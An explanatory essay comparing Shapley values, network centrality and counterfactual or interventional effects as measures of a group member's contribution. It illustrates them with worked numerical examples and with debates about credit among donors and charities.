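# Shapley values and network centrality as measures of members' contributions, and what they show about causes

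## What is being measured when a member of a group gets a score?

The Shapley value and network centrality measures are two kinds of score for the members of a group. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies groups whose members can act together and must then divide what they gain. A member's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the group could assemble. Centrality measures grew out of social network analysis and score a member by its position among the connections. Researchers now apply both to groups such as brain regions, donors who fund the same project and teams of AI agents. People tend to read the scores as showing who mattered, but "mattered" has several meanings, which a very small group can illustrate.

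### A team of three

Suppose three people, A, B and C, make something together, and we know how much each possible subset of them produces.

| Who works | Result |
|---|---|
| nobody | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A and C | 6 |
| B and C | 6 |
| A, B and C | 6 |

In game theory, each such selection is called a coalition, including the empty one and the whole team. The value function, v(S), gives the result for each coalition S, so v(AC) = 6 here. A group of n members has 2ⁿ coalitions, which means eight for this team and over a million for a group of twenty.

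A and B can replace each other, and having both is no better than having one. C produces nothing alone but triples the result of any coalition C joins. A member's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when that member joins it. C adds 0 to the empty coalition and 4 to A, B or the two together. A adds 2 to the empty coalition, 6 to C alone, and 0 to any coalition that already contains B. A therefore has several marginal contributions, and giving A a single score requires choosing one of them or combining them.

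### Four questions about one team

A request to score A, B and C can mean at least four things. The person asking may want to know what share of the 6 each should fairly get, who is well placed in the team, what would change if one of them left, or who caused the result on a particular day. The answers differ even in this example, where nobody disputes the numbers.

A fair division gives A and B equal shares because they add the same amounts to otherwise identical coalitions, and the three members' shares should add up to 6. Many splits meet both conditions, such as 2 each, or 4 to C and 1 each to A and B. Choosing one requires further principles, and Shapley found a set that leaves exactly one split.

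Such principles can work against other things people want from a score. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider an author who can reach the same result by several routes, each drawing on different people's earlier work. Suppose a rule gives out the whole value of the result as credit, gives none to anyone who adds nothing by any route, and gives for two results together the sum of what it gives for each. They prove that such a rule must ignore the routes the author did not take. The author can then get the most credit by taking a poor route. This happens if the author alone produces something of small value by that route, while a predecessor supplies all of a much larger value by every other route.

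A member's leave-one-out effect is the value of the whole group minus its value without that member. Without C the result falls from 6 to 2, so C's effect is 4. A and B each have an effect of 0, because each covers for the other. These effects add up to 4, so they cannot serve as a division of 6. The separate effects of A and B also cannot be used to predict that the result drops to 0 if both leave.

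Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a work of moral philosophy, gives cases in which people die because someone confuses their share of the credit for a rescue with the difference they make to it. A hundred trapped miners can be saved if four people stand on a platform that raises their lift. Four are ready to do it, and a fifth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. If all five stand on the platform and divide the credit equally, each gets twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the fifth person's presence saves nobody, and the ten people elsewhere die. A share can also understate the difference a person makes. If only four people are available, each has a share of twenty-five lives, but if any one of the four stays away, all hundred miners die. Leaving to save fifty others would therefore be a mistake, even though fifty is more than twenty-five. Parfit argues that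 a person deciding how to do the most good should compare the consequences of each choice and disregard the shares.

Answering the question about a particular day requires facts that are not in the table. Suppose that on one Tuesday all three come in. A writes a draft, C turns it into the finished product, and a draft by B goes unused. Most people would say that A and C caused Tuesday's 6. Yet A's leave-one-out effect is still 0, because C would have used B's draft if A's had not been there. A and B are also interchangeable in the value function.

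### Networks

Centrality measures score members by their position in a network. A network consists of nodes, here one for each member, and edges, which join pairs of nodes. One could draw an edge between two members of the team whenever they produce more together than the sum of what they produce apart. This rule connects C to both A and B, but doesn't connect A and B to each other. Common centrality measures rank C first because it has the most connections and the only path from A to B runs through it.

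That ranking depends on what an edge stands for. If an edge meant that two members share an office, A and B might be connected and C might have no edges, even though the table of values would be the same. Edges can also have a weight, such as the number of messages, or a direction, as when A sends work to C but C sends none back.

A network whose edges have no direction does not show who affects whom. In *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, Dablander and Hinne (2019) describe a common practice in psychology and neuroscience of drawing an edge wherever two variables remain correlated after controlling for all the others. An edge between fatigue and poor sleep is then the same whether fatigue disturbs sleep or poor sleep causes fatigue. They warn that, without further assumptions or experiments, researchers cannot conclude that a central node in such a network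 is causally powerful.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph looks like a directed network, but its arrows have a fixed meaning. The nodes are variables, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, this requires that changing X can make a difference to Y even when one holds the other variables in the graph fixed at suitable values. Behind the graph stands a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its direct causes and, where needed, on chance. For the team, let a, b and c equal 1 when A, B or C is at work and 0 otherwise. One equation then reproduces the whole table:

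result = max(a, b) × (2 + 4c)

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The notation do(a = 0) stands for an intervention that keeps A away. To work out the consequences, one replaces the equation that normally determines a with a = 0 and leaves every other equation alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a gas grill, someone who forces the flame to low changes how well the meat cooks but not the gas level, because the gas level is a cause of the flame, not an effect.

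The equations also show that removing a member can change who else takes part, so the result may differ from the table's row for the remaining members. Suppose that C always comes in, and that B comes in exactly when A stays away, so that b = 1 − a. On an ordinary day A and C produce 6. Under do(a = 0), the equation for b still holds, so B comes in and the result is again 6. To get the result for C alone, which is 0, we have to keep both A and B away with do(a = 0, b = 0).

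A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses a bet to distinguish this from the effect of an intervention. A player is offered $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, calls heads and loses. In general, calling heads instead of tails has no effect on a player's chances of winning, but given that this coin came up tails, calling tails would have won the $10,000.

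The simplest account of causation is counterfactual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the basic idea is that one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Tuesday's drafts are a problem for this account, because the team would have produced 6 even without A's draft.

Courts draw the same distinction between general effects and single events. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a suit by more than three thousand women who said that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and, separately, that it had caused theirs. A patient deciding whether to take the drug needs to know only about its general effect. When a patient has taken it and fallen ill, both events are known, but it is uncertain whether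 the drug caused the illness.

### Confounders

Most scores come from records rather than experiments. Records can be misleading when there is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. In a textbook case that Dablander and Hinne use, the numbers of storks and babies rise together, plausibly because economic development drives both.

In a team, the difficulty of the tasks can do the same. Suppose a team takes on 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. Easy tasks succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 30%, whoever works on them. One member, M, has no effect on success, but works on 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones.

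| | Easy tasks that succeed | Hard tasks that succeed | All tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With M | 360 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 390 of 500 (78%) |
| Without M | 90 of 100 | 120 of 400 | 210 of 500 (42%) |

M appears to raise the success rate by 36 percentage points. Among easy tasks, however, the rate is 90% with or without M, and among hard tasks it is 30% either way. The difference between observing M at work and sending M to work comes down to the weights:

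P(success | M works) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

P(success | do(M works)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

The observed rate weights easy and hard tasks by their shares among the tasks M did. The rate under intervention weights them by their shares among all the tasks, because M would face that mixture if somebody assigned M to every task. Keeping M away from every task also gives a rate of 0.60, so the effect is zero.

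*How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) explains what such a repair requires, using the example of hospitals that adopt an imaginary prenatal programme. If specialised hospitals have better outcomes anyway and are also more likely to adopt the programme, adopters and non-adopters have to be compared within each type of hospital. This comparison gives the causal effect only if adopters and non-adopters of the same type would have fared alike under the same programme. Each type must also include both adopters and non-adopters. Similarly, if M had never worked on a hard task, we could not estimate M's effect on hard tasks from the records. It must also be clear what "without" means, because a hospital without the programme follows some other standard of care, and a task without M may go to a colleague or to nobody. Randomisation makes the groups comparable. If a coin flip decided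 which tasks M worked on, the tasks with and without M would have about the same mix of easy and hard ones, and would also be similar in ways nobody had thought to record.

M is invented, but the same pattern appears in real records. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, from five AI agents over about eight months starting in December 2024. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly wrote documentation would have a higher acceptance rate for that reason alone. Overall, projects accepted 77.9% of changes from OpenAI Codex and 61.6% from Devin, an agent made by Cognition. Devin was slightly ahead on changes to tests, 64.7% to 59.6%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The mix of tasks doesn't fully explain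 Codex's overall lead, since Codex also led on bug fixes alone, 83.0% to 45.6%. That comparison still doesn't account for the users' skill or the projects' strictness, and Pinna and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from it.

### A correct answer to a different question

The figure of 36 points for M is calculated correctly, and it is the right one for forecasting, because a person who knows only that M worked on a task should expect success 78% of the time. But it is the wrong figure for a manager deciding whether to give M more tasks. If the manager enters 42 as the value without M and 78 as the value with M, M's marginal contribution comes out at 36, and dividing credit fairly afterwards will not correct it.

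Many medical trials raise the same question, because some patients do not take the treatment assigned to them. Comparing the groups as assigned gives the effect of assignment, which shrinks as more patients depart from their assigned treatment. People often call that estimate biased towards zero. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) answer in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* that it is a sound estimate of the effect of assignment, and that the criticism makes sense only if the goal was to estimate the effect of following the treatment. Estimating that effect takes extra assumptions, which the trial's data cannot verify. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that all quantitative researchers should define their target quantity in terms that do not depend on any statistical model.

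For the team of three, this means asking where the table came from. The 6 for A and C may be their average output on randomly chosen days when they were sent to work without B. Or it may be their average on days when B was simply away. If B tends to stay away when the work is easy, the 6 partly reflects the easy work rather than what A and C can do. The two tables could contain the same numbers and give the same scores, but only the table from the experiment would be a safe guide to letting B go.

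## How does the Shapley value divide credit?

We calculate Shapley values from the team's table the same way wherever its numbers came from, so we can take those numbers as given here.

### The problem Shapley set himself

Shapley wanted to measure what the chance to play a game is worth to each player, not to divide the credit for finished work. Game theory assumes that players can put a number on every prospect a game might lead to, and one such prospect is having to play another game. For example, someone offered a seat at a negotiation may want to know what the seat is worth before knowing how the talks will go. In his 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, Shapley pointed out that without a way to value playing a game, the theory could handle only fairly simple situations, in which no game depends on another. He set out to deduce a value for each player from three axioms.

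Shapley took some assumptions from the earlier theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Players cooperate, they measure their gains on a common scale and can transfer them like money, and the value function contains everything that matters about the game. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes v(S) in this theory as the amount that the players in S can be sure of winning whatever the others do. The team's table instead gives what each coalition produces when the others stay away.

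A player's Shapley value is a forecast of what the game is worth to that player. The values can also be used to divide what the whole group gets, because they add up to that amount. One early use was sharing joint costs, the subject of Shubik's *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984). Shubik had suggested reinterpreting Shapley's axioms in 1962.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

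Imagine that the members arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely, and that each arrival gets credit for the change in v. A member's Shapley value is the credit it can expect:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, and P is the set of members who arrive before i. The team has six orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 4 |
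| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 5/3 | 5/3 | 8/3 |

A's marginal contribution depends on who is already there but not on the order in which they came. We can therefore group the orders by the coalition that A, or any member i, finds on arrival. The members of S can come before i in |S|! different orders, and the n − |S| − 1 members who follow i can come in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Multiplying the two gives the number of orders in which i finds exactly S, and dividing by n! gives the probability of finding S:

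φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This time the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. With three members, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each colleague alone and 1/3 for both colleagues together. A's value is (1/3 × 2) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/6 × 6) + (1/3 × 0) = 5/3, as before.

The factorials make a member equally likely to arrive in any of the n positions, so each size of coalition has a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. Shapley used this to value a landlord who owns a field but does no work, and the peasants who farm it. Suppose there are three peasants, and the crop is worth 6, 10 or 12 with one, two or three of them at work. The landlord is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last, adding 0, 6, 10 or 12, so the landlord's Shapley value is the average, 7. Each peasant gets 5/3, a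 third of the remaining 5. In a competitive labour market, each peasant would instead earn what the last labourer adds, which is 2, and the landlord would keep 6. The competitive wage can be higher or lower than the Shapley value, depending on how quickly the output added by each extra labourer falls.

### Why the axioms leave only one rule

Averaging over orders looks like one reasonable choice among many. The case for it comes from the axioms, which Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, list in their usual modern form:

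- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N), the value of the whole group N.
- Symmetry: a member's score does not depend on its name, so members who add the same amounts to the same coalitions get equal scores.
- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
- Additivity: if we add two games with the same members together, each member's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the two games.

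Shapley had three axioms because one of his covered both efficiency and null players.

The proof of uniqueness breaks the game into pieces so simple that the axioms settle each one. In a unanimity game for S, any coalition that contains all of S gets 1 and every other coalition gets 0. We can write every value function as a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by some number. These multipliers are the Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of S is what S produces beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

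d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T), summed over every non-empty T inside S but smaller than S

A and B, for example, have dividends of 2 each, but together they produce only 2, so the dividend of AB is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. It is negative because A and B duplicate each other's work. A and C together produce 6, which is 4 more than the sum of their separate dividends, so AC has a dividend of 4. The dividends of all the smaller coalitions add up to 10, but the whole team produces 6, so ABC has a dividend of −4.

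Each piece is the unanimity game for some S, multiplied by d(S). Members outside S never change the result, so by the null player axiom they score zero. Members of S are interchangeable, so by symmetry they score the same. Their scores add up to d(S) by efficiency, so each scores d(S)/|S|, even when d(S) is negative. By additivity, a member's score in the full game is the sum of its scores in the pieces.

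| Coalition | Dividend | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| B | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| C | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| AB | −2 | −1 | −1 | – |
| AC | 4 | 2 | – | 2 |
| BC | 4 | – | 2 | 2 |
| ABC | −4 | −4/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Total | 6 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 8/3 |

No step involved a choice, so at most one rule can satisfy the four axioms. The average over orders satisfies all four. In every order, the marginal contributions add up to v(N), because each arrival starts from the value the previous one reached. A null player adds zero in every order. If two members are interchangeable, swapping their places in an order swaps their marginal contributions, so their averages over all orders are equal. A member's marginal contribution in a combined game is the sum of their marginal contributions in its parts.

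### Uniqueness without additivity

Additivity is the axiom most open to objection because it ties the team's scores to scores in other games, including games that nobody plays. It is hard to see why a fair division of 6 should depend on a game in which the whole team loses 4 and every smaller coalition gets nothing.

One reply is that the proof needs far fewer games than it seems to. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) showed that the axioms need only be applied to games built by adding and subtracting the original game's subgames. A subgame is the game that remains when only some of the members can take part.

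The Shapley value can also be derived from the game and its subgames alone. Economists have long favoured paying people their marginal contributions, but the leave-one-out effects generally don't add up to v(N). Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes a solution that he and Andreu Mas-Colell devised. They assign each coalition a single number, its potential P, and compute the leave-one-out effects from P instead of v. The only requirement is that within each coalition these effects add up to v. If the empty coalition has a potential of 0, then P is 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. For A and B together, (P − 2) + (P − 2) must equal 2, so P is 3. In the same way, P is 4 for AC and for BC, and 17/3 for the whole team. Removing A lowers the potential from 17/3 to 4, which again gives A a Shapley value of 5/3, and removing C lowers it from 17/3 to 3, which gives C 8/3.

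Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. The result appeared in a journal in 1985. Strong monotonicity requires that a member's score not fall when a game changes so that the member's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. So a member whose marginal contributions all stay the same keeps the same score, even if other members' contributions change. The proof uses only this consequence of strong monotonicity.

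A simplified version of the proof uses induction on the number of non-zero dividends. If there are none, every coalition produces zero, and symmetry and efficiency give everyone a score of zero. Otherwise, suppose the rule gives the Shapley value in every game with fewer non-zero dividends. If a coalition with a non-zero dividend does not include A, deleting that dividend leaves A's marginal contributions unchanged, so A's score and Shapley value also stay the same. The two are equal in the smaller game, so they are equal in the original. In the team, this settles all three scores, because A is not in BC, B is not in AC and C is not in AB. Some games have members who belong to every coalition with a non-zero dividend. These members are interchangeable, so they share equally what remains of the total after the others receive their scores.

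Another replacement for additivity rules out a form of cheating. Basteck and Huettner (2023) require that no coalition can raise its members' total score by shifting worth among its subcoalitions or by lowering its own worth. The Shapley value is again the only measure that satisfies this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom.

The four derivations start from different requirements, but they all keep efficiency. Without it, many other rules become possible.

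### Other ways to weight the coalitions

A semivalue is a weighted average of a member's marginal contributions to coalitions. Coalitions of the same size get the same weight, but the weight can vary with size. The Shapley value gives each size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf introduced in 1965 to measure voting power, gives every coalition the same weight, so the middle sizes, which have the most coalitions, count most.

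| Total weight on coalitions of 0, 1 and 2 others | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (working alone) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (Shapley) | 5/3 | 5/3 | 8/3 | 6 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 (Banzhaf) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 1 (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

C ranks last if we count only what each member does alone, and first under the other three rules. The Banzhaf scores add up to 7, which is more than the team's total of 6. Scaling them down makes them add up to 6, but Tarkowski and colleagues note that the scaled scores no longer satisfy additivity.

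Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out which rules remain once efficiency goes. Besides symmetry and linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity, they kept two conditions. No score may be negative if adding members never lowers v, and members who always add the same amount must score that amount. For rules that apply to groups of every size, their result has a simple reading. Suppose that each of the other members is present with probability t, independently of the rest, and take the expected marginal contribution. Every such rule averages this expectation over some distribution of t. The Banzhaf value fixes t at 1/2, and the Shapley value treats all values of t from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For A, the expected marginal contribution is

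2(1 − t)² + 6t(1 − t)

because A adds 2 when both colleagues are away, 6 when only C is present and nothing when B is present. The formula gives 2 when t is 1/2 and averages 5/3 over all values of t. Dubey and colleagues also show that the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

Semivalues assume that members can work together in any combination. The Owen value, from 1977, is for groups that already have subgroups, such as departments or political blocs. It averages only over the orders in which each subgroup arrives as a block. Suppose A and C share an office and B works elsewhere. The possible orders are ACB, CAB, BAC and BCA, and the averages are 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. B scores less than A because B can no longer arrive after C but before A, which was B's only chance to add 6. If A and B share the office instead, all three members score 2. The Owen value is efficient in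 both cases, but it can give A and B different scores even though they are interchangeable in the table. The Myerson value is the corresponding rule for groups in which network connections, rather than fixed subgroups, limit who can work together.

### The cost of 2ⁿ coalitions

An exact calculation generally needs v for every coalition, which means about a million values for 20 members and a billion for 30. This matters most when each value requires a new experiment. Some games need far fewer values. The landlord's crop, for example, depends only on how many peasants work, so four numbers were enough to value everyone.

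When there is no shortcut, one can estimate the Shapley value by drawing random orders of the members and averaging each member's marginal contributions. Each order requires computing at most n values of v and gives one marginal contribution for every member. The estimate has no systematic error because the Shapley value is an average over random orders. The members' estimates add up to v(N) exactly because their contributions do so in every order.

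The random error is typically about σ/√m, where m is the number of sampled orders and σ is the standard deviation of the member's marginal contribution across orders. A's contributions in the six possible orders are 2, 2, 0, 0, 6 and 0, so σ is about 2.1. The typical error is 0.21 after 100 sampled orders and 0.021 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and members whose contributions vary most between orders need the most samples for the same accuracy.

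Usually nobody knows σ in advance, but there may be limits on what a member can add. If all of a member's marginal contributions lie within a range of width r, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance of an error larger than ε:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/r²)

For A, r is 6, so the formula gives 6,640 orders for a 95% chance that the estimate is within 0.1 of 5/3. The formula overestimates the number needed, and about 1,750 orders would be enough in practice. The number needed grows slowly with the size of the group. With 50 members whose contributions all lie within the same range of 6, about 13,700 orders give a 95% chance that all 50 estimates are within 0.1 of the exact values. That takes fewer than 700,000 values of v, compared with about 10¹⁵ for the exact calculation. Using more orders doesn't correct errors in v, such as those due to confounding.

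### The axioms as claims about causes

Suppose the table has no such errors and gives the result of sending in each coalition. Each marginal contribution is then the causal effect of adding one member to a particular coalition. The axioms concern how to combine these effects into a score, and some axioms rest more on facts about causes than others do.

Additivity is close to plain arithmetic here, though it is easy to dispute as a principle of fairness. If the team earns money from both sales and repairs, C's effect on total earnings is C's effect on sales plus C's effect on repairs. This is true in every coalition, so it is also true of any average across coalitions that uses the same weights for sales and repairs.

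The null player axiom also holds for any average of a member's effects, since an average of zeros is zero. But a score of zero doesn't show that a member has no effect, because good and bad effects can cancel out. Suppose two cooks can each make a dish worth 1 alone, but get in each other's way and produce nothing together. Each adds 1 when arriving first and subtracts 1 when arriving second, so both have a Shapley value of zero, even though each cook's presence always makes a difference.

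A and B are symmetric because each adds the same amount to any coalition of the other colleagues. Their average effects can still differ if they attend at different rates. Suppose that C comes in every day, B on 90% of days and A on 10%, with A's and B's attendance unrelated. Compared with keeping A at home, sending A in adds 6 only when B is away, which is 10% of the time, so it adds 0.6 on average. Sending B in adds 6 only when A is away, which is 90% of the time, so it adds 5.4 on average. Equal shares might still be fair, since A and B are equally capable, but a manager would be wrong to expect equal effects from them.

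Young's monotonicity condition is natural for causal scores, because any average of a member's own effects with fixed positive weights meets it. Percentages of the total can violate it. If C takes on a side job worth 6, regardless of who else is working, A's marginal contributions don't change and A's Shapley value stays at 5/3, but A's share of the total falls from 28% to 14%. Anyone who saw only the percentages might conclude that A had become less useful.

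Efficiency is a convention of fair division. The team's output of 6 is a causal effect of sending in everyone rather than nobody, and each order of arrival splits that effect into steps that are also causal effects. But if all three members arrive together, no fact about the team makes one order correct or gives all orders equal weight. Dubey and colleagues call efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, but drop it because they want to describe the prospects of different roles in a game.

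Efficiency also determines the weights, because among semivalues, only equal weights for every size of coalition make the scores add up to v(N). Those weights don't depend on how often each coalition occurs. If each member came in independently on 90% of days, the average effect of A's presence would be 0.56 and of C's, 3.96. The Shapley values of 5/3 and 8/3 would then overstate A's effect and understate C's, because they give too much weight to days when hardly anyone is there.

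Researchers also use these axioms where there is no payment to divide. In *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2024) adapts the Shapley value to train groups of AI agents that share a single reward, and counts efficiency and symmetry among the properties that make credit assignment fair. Credit in this setting is a signal for learning, so it should add up to the group's reward only if that helps the agents learn. Scores that add up to 7 instead of 6 would be no worse if the agents learned as much from them.

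## Is a fair share the same as the difference a member makes?

A manager who must let one person go, and chooses whoever has the lowest Shapley value, may not choose the person whose departure would reduce output least. The rule works in the team of three, where A and B have the lowest value, 5/3 each, and either can leave without any loss of output. But suppose that A and B could each produce 10, that having both were no better than having one, and that C always added 1. The Shapley values would be 5, 5 and 1. The manager would let C go and output would fall by 1, though it would not have fallen if A or B had left instead.

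In the original team, C ranks first on both measures. Its leave-one-out effect is 4, compared with 0 for both A and B. Its Shapley value is 8/3, compared with 5/3 for each of the others.

### Redundancy and synergy

Two members are redundant if they produce less together than the sum of what each produces alone, and they have synergy if they produce more. Here are three pairs that all produce 10:

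| Pair | Each alone | Together | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either would do | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| They work independently | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither can work without the other | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The Shapley value is 5 in every row, because the members of each pair are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 10. So someone who knows only that a member scores 5 can't tell whether removing that member would leave the output unchanged, halve it or eliminate it. For a pair, the Shapley value is the average of what a member produces alone and its leave-one-out effect. Redundancy makes the amount produced alone larger than the leave-one-out effect, and synergy makes it smaller.

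In larger groups, the Harsanyi dividends explain the gap. When A leaves, the team loses the dividend of every coalition that contains A, so A's leave-one-out effect is the sum of those dividends, 2 − 2 + 4 − 4 = 0. A's Shapley value includes only A's share of each dividend. Adding up everyone's leave-one-out effects therefore counts each pair's dividend twice and the trio's three times. In the team, counting the pairs' dividends a second time adds 6 and counting the trio's two more times subtracts 8, so the total is 4 instead of 6.

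Each leave-one-out effect also starts from the full team. If A, B and C leave one after another, the losses are 0, 6 and 0, which do add up to 6 because A has already left when B leaves. Any rule whose scores add up to 6 must give at least one member a score different from their leave-one-out effect.

### Joining a random coalition

A Shapley value has an exact causal meaning when the table comes from interventions. It is the expected effect of adding the member to a random group of the other members, where the group's size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1 and all groups of the same size are equally likely. For C, this is the average of 0, 4 and 4.

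Hardly anyone faces that choice. A person facing it would have to commit before learning who else will take part, think every number of colleagues from none to all equally likely, and have no influence over them. An early backer of a new project may be roughly in this position, but the manager of an existing team is not, because A and B are both there and removing C lowers the total by 4.

Some orderings almost never occur. Fisher's *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* discusses SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values to explain a predictive model's output. Doctors almost always examine a patient before requesting an x-ray, but SHAP gives both orderings equal weight, so it can underestimate what the exam usually contributes.

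Voting comes closer to the random coalition. In a majority vote among n people, each has a Shapley value of 1/n. That is also a voter's chance of deciding the result if every possible split among the other voters is equally likely. Parfit cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the result, which would match an equal share among a hundred million voters. The match depends on the race being close, because in a state that one candidate is sure to win, the chance is practically zero while the share stays the same.

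### Credit for donors and charities

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good for others with limited resources, have argued for years about which of the two scores to use. They call the leave-one-out effect "counterfactual impact". In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey (2018) warned of double counting with an example from the World Health Organization. In the 1990s, its separate groups used different methods to estimate deaths from each disease, and sometimes counted the same death two or three times.

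*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes how this can happen with donations. Victoria hears about effective altruism from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and gives $1 million to charities that Animal Charity Evaluators recommends. She would not have given the money effectively if either organisation had been missing, so each of the three has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. The essay defends each figure and says the mistake is to add them up. Removing all three together is a different intervention, and it would also lose the charities $1 million.

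The difference a donor makes can depend on what other donors would have done without it. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation puts $1 million into bed nets, and Britain's aid department would have put in $500,000 if the foundation had not. The department instead spends its $500,000 on something half as valuable, equivalent to $250,000 of nets. The foundation's effect is its $1 million plus that $250,000, minus the $500,000 of nets the department would have funded, which makes $750,000. Its Shapley value is $875,000, halfway between that effect and the $1 million it would achieve alone.

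Organisations that raise money for charities try to estimate their counterfactual impact. Giving What We Can's *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (Whitfield, 2025) recommends multiplying the donations an organisation influenced by the proportion it caused. Giving What We Can's best guess of that proportion for its own pledgers was 30% in 2020–2022, with a more sceptical estimate of 17%. Whitfield suggests basing the estimate partly on donor surveys and weighting the answers by the amount given, because some organisations find that large donors are less likely to say the organisation caused their gift.

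In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) thinks counterfactual impact is the wrong measure even before anyone adds up the members' impacts. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. His main example comes from a comment on the essay about Victoria. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each.

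| Total good | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to Q | 10 | 20 |

Alice and Bob can fund P together, which produces 15, or fund Q and R separately, which produces 10 each. P achieves nothing with only half its funding, so if both are giving to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. Alice's impact would be only 10 if she moved her money to Q, so she stays, and Bob stays for the same reason. Together they produce 15 when they could have produced 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if both support P and 10 if they separate, so two donors who maximise their Shapley values would choose Q and R.

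### What the others will do

*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes a comment in which the philosopher Toby Ord changes one detail of this example. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P, Alice can complete P and produce 15 or give to Q and produce 10. If she compared her 7.5 share of P with the 10 from Q, she would give to Q and make the world worse. Ord suggests treating people as players only while their decisions are still "live". Bob's payment then becomes part of the background, Alice is the only player, and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

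Sempere answers that this disagreement is really about decision theory. If Alice always completes what Bob has started, Bob can commit early to a favourite cause and draw her money away from better ones. Sempere therefore prefers theories in which Alice chooses a policy by considering how others would respond to it. Under causal decision theory, which he suspects Ord of using, she would consider only what her act will cause. The worry about early commitments is reasonable, but it is mostly about consequences. If Alice's policy changes what Bob does, she can count that change among the policy's effects without dividing any credit.

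Parfit had already described problems like Alice and Bob's, in which two people get the best result if both do one thing, a second-best result if both do the other, and a bad result if they fail to match. Each can make the best choice given what the other does and still end up with second best. He concluded that people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better, and whether they could have persuaded it to do so. Asking this would lead Alice to call Bob and suggest that they separate, because 20 is more than 15.

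*Cooperative or competitive altruism* argues for Shapley values using the example of the Covid-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna. Given the other two, each vaccine seems to have made little difference. Each team's expected difference was also low before anyone knew which vaccines would work. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, a particular team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5% across the three teams, but the chance of at least one vaccine is 87.5%. The Shapley value divides the 87.5% equally, giving each team about 29%.

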